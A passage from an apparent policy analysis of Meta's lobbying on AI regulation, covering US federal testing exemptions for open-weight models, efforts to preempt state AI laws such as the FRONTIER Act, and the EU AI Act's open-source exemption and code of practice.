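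This request has little to do with openness. Companies need the same books and articles to train closed models, and OpenAI had asked for the same protection in 2025. Any copyright rules that hold back American open models also hold back American closed ones, so relaxing them would not by itself shift the balance between the two.

The request on distillation is more closely tied to open models, because smaller developers can use distillation to narrow the gap with the leaders cheaply. In its essay, Meta defends the principle "that you can learn from anything you can observe". This goes well beyond the letter the company had just signed. Any paying customer can observe what a closed model writes, so on its face the principle would cover someone who collects millions of answers from a rival's model, in breach of the rival's terms, to train a competing model. The letter's signatories had left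 such cases to "targeted legal and commercial frameworks".

Meta didn't need to win this point to build its own new model. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports that Meta trained Muse Glimmer by distilling its own Muse Spark, and nobody objects to a company doing that. The principle would matter if Meta wanted to learn from OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, but it would equally let them learn from Meta's, so it isn't wholly self-serving. Zuckerberg also opposed restrictions on foreign open models, which compete directly with Meta's. That is some evidence that he believes the argument rather than just finding it useful.

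Reuters reported no federal commitment on either data or distillation.

### Open-weight models and the voluntary federal tests

Meta got a much better outcome on government testing. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary programme under which companies would submit their most advanced models for government review, focusing on those that are good at hacking. On 4 August officials told AI companies that the government would not test open-weight models. CNA's *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* attributes this to two people familiar with the discussions and says the rules were unpublished.

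Reports differ on how far the exemption goes. The Straits Times emphasized that it would spare Chinese open-weight models. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) described an exemption for open models made by American companies, and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) described one for lower-cost "open" models. All three descriptions are consistent with an exemption for every open-weight model, but nobody outside the discussions could check the wording.

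According to Ramkumar, the programme covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. His sources expected this to include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and thought Meta might not have to submit anything. Its open models were exempt, and its closed ones were perhaps not good enough at hacking to qualify. The exemption still helped Meta, because less than a week later Reuters reported that the company planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model, which the new rules allowed it to do without a federal test. The tests were voluntary for everyone, but executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping them would be risky, especially if safety concerns came up later.

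On safety grounds alone, the exemption seems backwards, because open-weight models most need testing before release. But there are two decent arguments for it. The government can't make a Chinese company submit its model, so testing only American open models would slow them down while Chinese rivals went ahead. And if open models trail closed ones, officials will already have seen the same abilities in the closed models they tested. The second argument depends on the size of the gap, which NTIA had recommended measuring in 2024. Reuters' description of the leading Chinese models suggests that little of the gap was left.

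The case that Meta influenced this decision is stronger than the case that it influenced the Action Plan. Meta had signed the open letter eleven days earlier, and its staff took part in the discussions. But so did staff from Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang had publicly defended open weights, and from Anthropic, whose chief executive wanted the opposite outcome. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that the administration wanted to support American open models and that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation. Officials with those views may not have needed much persuading. Zuckerberg's essay can't have contributed, because he published it six days after the meeting.

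The exemption may not last. On the day of the meeting, five Democratic senators asked Trump to work with Congress on a law making testing permanent for the most advanced American models. Democrats have since won both houses. The senators also warned against "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on American models while cheaper Chinese ones were easier to use, so a bill from them would not necessarily be strict on open-weight models.

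### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Zuckerberg and the leaders of other large technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising that their companies would police themselves. Anastasakos reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

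The committee resembles an arrangement that Zuckerberg had already announced in his August essay. He said Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them, and he suggested that the whole industry could use a similar process. The White House may have taken the idea from him, but no public evidence shows this, and board committees are common. The outside auditor goes further than anything he had offered.

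The accord gave Meta the federal approach based on voluntary commitments that it had been requesting since its comments to NTIA, and it let the company decide whether to publish a model's weights. Earlier that year, NetChoice, one of Meta's trade groups, had objected to compulsory audits in Illinois. A few months later, Zuckerberg agreed in the accord to an outside auditor. If Meta shared NetChoice's objection, it seems to have objected more to the legal requirement than to the audit itself.

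## The campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws

While trade groups fought state AI bills one at a time, the technology industry also asked the federal government to override them all at once. Under the US Constitution, valid federal law is superior to state law, and a federal law preempts state laws when it displaces them on the same matter. Since 2025, supporters of preemption have tried a statute, an executive order and a statement by a federal agency, though only the statute could preempt state laws by itself.

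### What each route can do to a state law

Congress can write into a statute that states may not regulate a subject, and courts will then refuse to enforce state laws on it. A statute without such a clause still displaces a state law if nobody could obey both, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. Congress can also choose between a federal ceiling, which stops states from demanding more than the federal law does, and floor preemption, which lets them demand more but not less.

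A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, because an order only directs his own officials. He can have the Justice Department sue the state and have agencies withhold grants where the statute governing the grants allows it. The state law stays in force until a court blocks it or the state repeals or amends it.

A federal agency can sometimes preempt state law with a regulation if Congress has given it authority over the subject. A policy statement is weaker because it only explains how the agency interprets existing law. Judges are free to interpret that law differently, though a company challenging a state law would still cite the statement.

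### The ten-year moratorium

The House version of Trump's 2025 budget bill would have banned state regulation of AI for ten years without replacing it with federal rules. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules* relays a Financial Times report that Chip Pickering, a former congressman who runs the trade association INCOMPAS, lobbied for the ban on behalf of members including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Google. None of the four would comment, according to AppleInsider's *Meta, Amazon, and more want 10 year ban on states regulating AI*.

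Meta belonged to INCOMPAS, which lobbied for the moratorium, but membership alone doesn't show that Meta asked for the lobbying. INCOMPAS probably wasn't acting against Meta's wishes, though, since Meta had complained about the cost of differing state rules in its own submission to the White House earlier that year.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) reported that by late June the industry had persuaded the administration and Republican leaders to back the ban, while a handful of Republicans called it a giveaway to the biggest technology companies. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the tax bill.

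Meta kept pushing for federal preemption after that defeat. In August, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) named it with OpenAI and Google among the companies pressing the White House and Congress to block state rules. This is better evidence of Meta's position than the INCOMPAS lobbying because it concerns the company itself. Meta also began funding a super PAC for California races that month, which suggests it wasn't counting on Congress to block state laws.

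### An order, a framework and an agency statement

In November 2025 Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). On 11 December he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. States with "onerous" AI rules would also lose access to some funding from BEAD, a federal broadband programme.

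The legal theory was doubtful from the start. In IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*, a commentator on the draft order observed that the Justice Department normally intervenes when Congress has set a clear federal standard, but Congress had set none here. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes his objections to each of the administration's moves.

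He is right about the president's formal powers, but a lawsuit can influence a state before a court rules. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and the state replaced the law in May 2026 before any ruling. EPIC complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements. The suits may not have been Colorado's only reason for replacing the law.

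The White House's legislative framework of 20 March 2026 asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" but did not itself change any state law. The technology industry and venture capitalists praised the framework, while legislators in states with AI laws criticized it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026).

On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the proposal, a law like Colorado's original act would be "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC responded that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The proposal's wording gives EPIC some support, since it makes preemption depend on a conflict with federal law, which a court would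 have to find.

Meta's part in these three steps is harder to establish than its part in the 2025 lobbying. Broadband Breakfast reports the administration's moves and EPIC's replies without attributing any position to Meta. A companion piece, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), presents the industry's side through Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, one of Meta's trade associations. Schruers speaks for many companies, so his statements are only indirect evidence of what Meta wanted. Meta may also have lobbied in ways the press did not report.

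### The Great American AI Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill. According to LawAI, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed and wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her. On 4 June 2026 they published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act.

Unlike the moratorium, the draft offered federal rules in exchange for limits on state laws. Large developers would have had to write safety plans and report serious incidents. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that a federal centre for AI standards would also have received $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. For three years, states would have lost the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still have regulated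 how people used or deployed them.

Trahan's office said the draft would displace a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and would "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

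Critics in both parties objected. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that the draft turned the existing floor of state laws into a federal ceiling. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In a 16 June letter reported by Broadband Breakfast, 203 state legislators from 42 states warned that the industry would use the clause to get state measures struck down in court.

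The legislators had reason to worry, because development and use are hard to separate. A state ban on chatbots encouraging self-harm, for example, would nominally regulate use, but a developer might have to retrain its model to comply and could then argue that the state was regulating development. The draft would have left judges to decide such cases one by one.

### The FRONTIER Act and its price

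Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill on 23 July, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under its preemption clause, Section 9(b), no state may "adopt or enforce" a law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage them, and incident reporting.

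Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), states could still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, regulate people who use or deploy AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases. California's law on training data would probably survive too, since the preemption clause covers disclosures about training only when they relate to catastrophic risk. But Section 9 drops the three-year limit and has no end date.

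The bill's other sections may matter as much to Meta as the preemption clause. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a licensed outside body to continually assess whether they were adequately controlling catastrophic risks. Meta would almost certainly meet those tests if it has trained a model above the compute threshold.

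The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90 days, with renewals. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day. The bill's definition of "deploy" includes letting others copy or modify a model, so such an order could stop Meta from publishing weights.

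An order would also normally cover fine-tuned versions of the model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew of the order and acted with them. It would not seem to bind a stranger who had already downloaded the weights and acted alone. The power would therefore be useful mainly before release, which is also when it would most interfere with Meta's plans.

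Meta's push for a single national rule could therefore conflict with its push for open models. A national rule would spare Meta from separate state requirements, but this one, unlike the moratorium, would also give the federal government the power to block open releases, which no state has.

### Floor preemption and a worked example

On 19 November 2026, after the midterm elections, Trahan published a section-by-section outline that converts Section 9(b) into floor preemption. The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. By the end of November she had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast.

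The yearly outside audits that Illinois's SB 315 requires from 2028 are a good test of the difference. They plainly fall within one of the three areas that Section 9(b) covers. None of the exceptions would apply, since the audits target developers and don't concern minors, state purchases or the use of AI by others. Whether they are preempted therefore depends on the meaning of "new", which the federal bill doesn't define.

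"New" could mean later than the federal law. Illinois enacted SB 315 seventeen days before the FRONTIER Act was introduced, so on this reading its audit requirement would survive. A developer might still argue that a duty that begins in 2028 is new if Congress acts in 2027.

The word could also mean additional to what the federal law requires. The FRONTIER Act has its own annual audit of whether a large developer has complied with its published safety plan, so for a company like Meta, the Illinois audit would mostly duplicate the federal one. But the federal audit applies only to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A frontier developer with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $800 million on AI over that period would need an audit under Illinois law but not under federal law. Under this reading, the Illinois requirement would be void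 for that developer because it would add to its federal duties.

The sponsors evidently intended a broader result. The July *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the clause as aimed at state frontier laws and names SB 315, California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act. That description makes sense only if the clause covers existing laws. But judges start from a statute's text, and "new" does not naturally describe a law that a state has already enacted.

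| Illinois rule | "New" means later than the federal law | "New" means additional to the federal law | Sponsors' July description | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 315 audit of a company like Meta | Probably survives | Mostly survives, as a duplicate | Void | Survives if more protective; unclear if merely equal |
| SB 315 audit of the $600 million company | Probably survives | Void | Void | Survives |
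| Hypothetical 2028 law that bans release until a model passes an audit | Void | Void | Void | Survives |

Section 9(b) would therefore probably preempt at least part of SB 315, though Illinois would have a respectable case against preemption. Even if Illinois lost, state attorneys general could opt in to enforcing the federal audit.

Illinois's audit requirement would be much more likely to survive under a federal floor, but someone would have to decide what "more protective" means. Illinois's law covers some companies that the federal audit misses, but its largest fine is $3 million, which the federal fine of up to $1 million a day could exceed on the fourth day. If courts compared the laws as a whole, they might find Illinois's weaker. Comparing them duty by duty would be fairer to the state, and Trahan's final text should say which comparison applies.

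A federal floor would give the industry little of what it has campaigned for, because it would displace only state laws weaker than the federal standard. A company that meets the federal standard will usually meet those weaker laws too, so removing them saves it almost nothing.

### The patchwork argument

The industry's main argument for preemption is that companies can't sensibly follow fifty sets of rules. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 (about 12%) became law. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

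Nearly all of that, about $561 billion, is extra tax revenue that Wagener attributes to faster adoption of AI. Federal taxes take roughly 17% of American output, so the estimate implies something like this much additional output over the period:

$561 billion ÷ 0.17 ≈ $3.3 trillion

This is a very large benefit to expect from removing 131 laws and preventing others. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. For the estimate to hold, state rules would have to be a major reason businesses aren't using AI.

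The number of laws is also a poor argument for the FRONTIER Act in particular. When CCIA published its analysis, California's SB 53 was in force, but the other two frontier laws the sponsors named as targets had not been signed. Section 9(b) would give companies little relief from the other 130 laws.

Schruers made the case more concretely at a panel on 1 December 2026, covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He said some states require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do so. That is a real problem, but the FRONTIER Act expressly leaves age verification to the states. He also warned that inconsistent rules hurt small businesses most, which is plausible for AI laws generally but not for laws that apply only to developers of very large models.

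The better argument for a national frontier law is that future state laws may differ more than the current three, which are nearly alike apart from Illinois's audits. Other legislatures may define models, incidents and acceptable tests differently, and a developer would then have to run overlapping tests on one model that it releases everywhere at once.

Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican behind HB 286, replied that states can try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said of a freeze on state laws. The three-year term comes from the June draft, though Keith reports the remark as a criticism of the FRONTIER Act. Fiefia's objection applies more strongly to Section 9 as introduced, which would never expire.

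Fiefia accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep authority over matters such as fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. This division is fairly close to the one in the FRONTIER Act, but it is in some tension with his own bill, which he intends to reintroduce. If Section 9(b) passed first in its original form, it would probably void his bill's requirements for safety plans and incident reports but still let Utah require a child protection plan.

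Butler wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them, and he thinks ordinary preemption could then deal with any direct conflicts. Schruers said he wanted a harmonized national approach, not preemption "for its own sake." These positions are closer than they sound, because a federal law as strong as the strictest state law would leave states with little reason to add to it. The two still disagree about how strict the national standard should be and whether states could raise it later.

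### After the November elections

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats. It cites a Politico report that Trahan may advance the floor version without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors.

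The election makes a ceiling like Section 9(b) less likely, but it doesn't give Trahan the votes for a floor. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so she would need at least four Republican senators even if every Democrat agreed. Trump could then veto the bill, and he has asked for a minimally burdensome standard that overrides the states, nearly the opposite of a floor.

At the December panel, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year, and Schruers doubted that any law Congress passed would be comprehensive. The states may well act sooner. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November, and existing state AI laws remain enforceable unless a court blocks them or Congress preempts them.

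## Lobbying over open-source exemptions in the EU AI Act

The technology industry wants Congress to pass a single AI law for the whole US market. The European Union already has one for its own market, the AI Act, which, unlike California's SB 53, contains an exemption for open-source AI. The exemption is narrow, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the model Zuckerberg released with his 2024 letter, falls outside it on two grounds.

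### What the exemption covers

The Act has two open-source provisions. Article 2(12) concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. It exempts systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act unless they are high-risk, do something Article 5 prohibits, or fall under the transparency rules of Article 50. An open-source program for ranking applicants must still comply, because the Act treats hiring as a high-risk use.

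Article 53(2) concerns general-purpose models, so it matters more to Meta. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, frees the developer of a qualifying open model from two duties, keeping technical documentation for regulators and giving information to companies that build on the model. Article 54 adds a third relief, from having to appoint a representative in the EU. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out which duties remain:

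| Duty | Qualifying open-source model | Other general-purpose model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, for developers outside the EU | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
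| Model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

Providers of open-source models must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary, because publishing weights reveals little about the training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this reason, and it is a good one, since nobody can tell which books a model was trained on by reading its weights.

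The same reasoning explains why a systemic-risk model loses the exemption. Developers of open models have less paperwork to produce because their models are considered already transparent, but transparency doesn't make a dangerous model safe. Under a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, openness is not enough reason to excuse such a model from the Act's duties. For the most capable models, the EU therefore rejected the argument Zuckerberg would make in July 2024, that openness itself reduces the danger.

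The exemption gives little relief even to developers whose models qualify, because they have to publish much of the exempted documentation anyway if they want people to use their models. In *Open source and AI*, the French consultancy inno3 calls the open-source exclusion largely formal and complains that the Act's definition guarantees neither access to training data nor the practical ability to reproduce a model.

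### Llama 3.1 405B fails on licence and on compute

To qualify for the open-source exemptions, a licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The Llama 3.1 licence gives these rights to nearly everyone, but a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse.

The European Commission's guidelines list "usage restrictions triggered by user scale thresholds" among the terms that disqualify a licence from the Act's open-source exemptions, and Llama's licence clearly contains such a restriction. Llama's policy against uses such as weapons development is less of a problem because the guidelines allow proportionate restrictions aimed at serious risks to safety or fundamental rights. inno3 had worried that the Act would let companies publish models like Llama under restrictive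 terms and still call them open, but the guidelines are stricter on this point than it feared.

Meta could dispute the Commission's reading, though deleting the clause would be easier. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Meta could argue that a clause affecting a handful of giant companies does no harm to the researchers and small firms the exemption is meant to help. It would probably lose, because the Act requires a licence that allows use of the model and doesn't limit this requirement to small users.

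Deleting the disqualifying licence term would not be enough to exempt Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta trained the model with nearly four times the compute above which the Act presumes systemic risk. Meta may try to rebut that presumption by showing that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones, which would be a reasonable argument by now for a model from 2024. But even if the Commission accepted that argument, the current licence would still rule out the open-source exemption, and Meta would have to provide the documentation required for an ordinary general-purpose model.

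Meta has until 2 August 2027 to make the model comply with the rules for general-purpose models, because it released the model before those rules began to apply in August 2025. The guidelines do not require developers to retrain such older models where that is impossible.

### Muse Glimmer probably qualifies

Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small model, in August 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no user threshold. According to The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026), anyone can download the weights for free from Hugging Face. This matters because the AI Act's open-source exemption also excludes models that a company monetises, for instance by offering them only on its own website alongside advertising. To qualify, Meta must also publish the model's architecture and adequate information about how to use it.

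The compute test takes more work. Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and uses all of them on every token. By the usual formula, which the guidelines also give, it would reach the systemic-risk threshold after this many training tokens:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 30 × 10^9) ≈ 56 trillion

That is about three and a half times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. But Meta trained Muse Glimmer partly on the outputs of a larger model. Under the guidelines, the compute used to train the larger model doesn't count, but the compute it used to write unpublished training data does, including data that Meta later threw away.

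If Muse Glimmer was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, as Llama 3.1 405B was, its training would have taken about 2.8 × 10^24 operations, leaving 7.2 × 10^24 before the threshold. If the larger model used 400 billion parameters per token, generating each token would take about 8 × 10^11 operations, so it could generate about 9 trillion tokens before Muse Glimmer reached the threshold. Both assumptions are illustrative, but they suggest that Muse Glimmer is well below the threshold. The Commission could still designate it as a systemic-risk model based on its capabilities.

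The distillation rule is convenient for Meta because a company can train a large closed model, accept the full duties for that model, and distil it into a small open one that gets the exemption. The rule has a practical case, since a developer who distils somebody else's model may not know how much compute went into it. But regulators use compute to look for dangerous ability, and a distilled model can gain a good deal of that ability from the original without any of the original's compute being counted.

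The exemption is much less likely to help with Meta's larger models. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that in September 2026 Meta still planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 and had not decided about the more capable 1.3. She points out that frontier releases fall in the systemic-risk category, which the exemption does not cover. Releasing either model openly would then bring Meta no relief under the Act.

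### How the exemption came about

The Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, had neither an open-source exemption nor rules for general-purpose models. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states, added duties for general-purpose AI. Open-source developers worried that these duties would apply to people who only shared code.

The European Parliament responded in its June 2023 position by exempting open-source components, but it expressly excluded foundation models, which would face new duties whether or not they were open. This was a bad result for Meta, which released Llama 2 the following month.

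In July 2023, GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons, EleutherAI and others published a joint paper asking for lighter duties on open development and a clear definition of "open". Meta's Yann LeCun had already signed a letter in which more than 150 European executives and researchers warned that the Parliament's text would damage Europe's competitiveness. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for foundation models with codes of conduct. France wanted to protect Mistral, whose adviser Cédric O was a former French digital minister, and Germany had its own developer, Aleph Alpha.

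The December 2023 deal was a compromise. It imposed some binding duties on all general-purpose models but eased the documentation requirements for open ones, except those trained with more than 10^25 operations.

Meta's influence on the exemption is hard to establish. LeCun's signature shows only that a senior Meta scientist opposed the Parliament's approach, and the letter did not include a request for the exemption. Pressure from the open-source groups and the three governments is better documented. The groups had asked for proportionate duties, and the final text roughly provided them. The governments, unlike Meta, had votes in the Council and could threaten to block the whole law.

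The final terms also suited Mistral better than Meta. Mistral had released its first model under Apache 2.0, so it met the licence condition without changing anything. But Meta didn't do badly at the time. Its largest open model was Llama 2 70B, which it had trained on 2 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) ≈ 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

This is about a twelfth of the systemic-risk threshold, so in December 2023 no Llama model was close to losing the exemption because of its compute. Llama 3.1 405B exceeded the threshold seven months later. Meta's lobbying failed if it was meant to keep future models exempt. If Meta only wanted to protect the models it had already released, they were well below the compute limit, although its licence was still a problem.

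Three months after the EU settled on training compute as a measure, Meta complained to NTIA about that measure. The complaint is the clearest indication of what Meta disliked about the EU outcome.

### The open letter of September 2024

Meta's next big public effort in Europe was about data. In June 2024 it had paused plans to train AI on European users' public posts after the Irish Data Protection Commission asked it to. In July it said it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU.

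On 19 September Zuckerberg and executives from companies including Spotify, SAP and Ericsson signed an open letter that Meta had organised. They complained that European regulation had become fragmented and unpredictable, and warned that Europe would miss out on both open models and multimodal ones. They blamed data protection authorities for leaving companies unsure which data they could use for training, and asked for quick, consistent decisions.

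The complaint about uncertainty was fair, since a company can plan around a strict rule more easily than around one that regulators haven't settled. But the signatories also asked for decisions that would let companies train on European data, which a consistent regulator could still have forbidden. They mostly wanted authorities to change how they applied the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Like Meta's requests on training data in Washington, this had little to do with open weights or the AI Act's exemption.

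Meta released Llama 3.2 a week later, under a licence that denied rights to its multimodal versions to people and companies based in the EU. The Commission's later guidelines let developers check who downloads a model but not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. So while Meta was calling for open models in Europe, it issued a licence that would have fallen even further short of the EU's test of openness than Llama 3.1's does.

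### Why Meta refused the code of practice

The Act sets out its duties for general-purpose models in broad terms, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. It has three chapters, covering transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models.

On 18 July Joel Kaplan announced that Meta wouldn't sign the EU's AI Code of Practice (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". His reasons were that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and that some of its measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach*). He also thought it could slow AI development in Europe and hurt European companies (The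 Decoder, *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*).

The complaint about scope has some merit. The Act requires developers to have a policy for complying with copyright law. According to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*, the code also asks them to reduce the risk that a model produces infringing content and to set up a complaints service. A lawyer could reasonably call these additions to the Act's requirements. But they bind only companies that sign the code, and a company that dislikes them can comply with the Act in another way.

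The claim about uncertainty is weaker. A developer who signs knows what the Commission will look for, while one who refuses has to persuade it that another approach is good enough. Meta may have worried that signing would turn vague promises into enforceable ones, but Kaplan did not say which provisions he meant.

Kaplan also didn't base his case on open models, and openness doesn't explain Meta's refusal to sign very well. By July 2026 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Mistral and OpenAI both publish open weights. Mistral had asked the EU to delay the Act by two years, and signed after the Commission declined. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta could have done the same if copyright was its main objection.

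Meta is willing to sign some European codes. In July 2026 it agreed to one on labelling AI-generated content, as its European policy chief, Markus Reinisch, announced in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026). He noted that Meta had been working on such labels since February 2024, and warned that too many of them could confuse people. The code expanded on labelling Meta already did and did not affect whether Meta could release a model.

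### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to its digital laws. The AI part became law in 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those inside regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). From December 2026, it also bans AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material.

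Meta's position on the Omnibus is not clear from the public record. The data part of the Commission's proposal best fits Meta's earlier demands. It would confirm that developers can train AI on personal data under "legitimate interest", a legal ground that doesn't require consent. This is close to the request in the 2024 letter, though many other companies wanted it too.

Meta gained less from the AI part. The postponed rules apply mainly to companies that use AI in areas such as hiring or medical devices. The duties for general-purpose models, which Meta had objected to in July 2025, became enforceable on schedule.

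### What refusal has meant since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta's revenue is well over $100 billion a year, so it could be fined more than $3 billion, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

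Meta broke no rule by refusing to sign the code, and it has the same legal duties as a company that signed. Under the guidelines, the code is a straightforward way to demonstrate compliance, but only formal technical standards create a presumption of compliance. UGGC Avocats, which calls the code's voluntary status regrettable, instead describes signing as creating that presumption.

In practice, signing the code changes how the European Commission supervises a company. The Commission checks signatories mainly against the code. A company that hasn't signed must report what it does instead, and the Commission suggests that it compare its measures with the code's and explain the gaps. So Meta, which hasn't signed, may still have to measure itself against the code. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models, and it can't point to commitments under the code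 to reduce a fine.

The first formal requests for information went out in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. Some requests went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published training summaries nor joined informal talks with the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The Commission hasn't named the developers in the first group, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta was among them.

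OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed, but in November the Commission still asked them for more details of their recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). This suggests that a safety incident attracts more attention from the Commission than a missing signature does.

The consequences of Meta's refusal will depend on whether the Commission uses its stronger powers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years, and urged the Commission to act early. Trump has pushed against such enforcement. When the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, he accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened severe retaliation. Meta had asked Washington for protection from foreign regulators as early as 2024, and Trump's willingness to retaliate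 may help it more in Brussels than Kaplan's legal objections.

The Commission can order a developer to recall an open-weight model, but a recall can't remove copies that people have already downloaded, so the AI Office has to find any problem before release. The office encourages developers to work with it informally during training. In the first year it offered this help particularly to companies that followed the code, so that their models could reach the European market without delay.

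## The AI Alliance, the American Edge Project and the argument from competition with China

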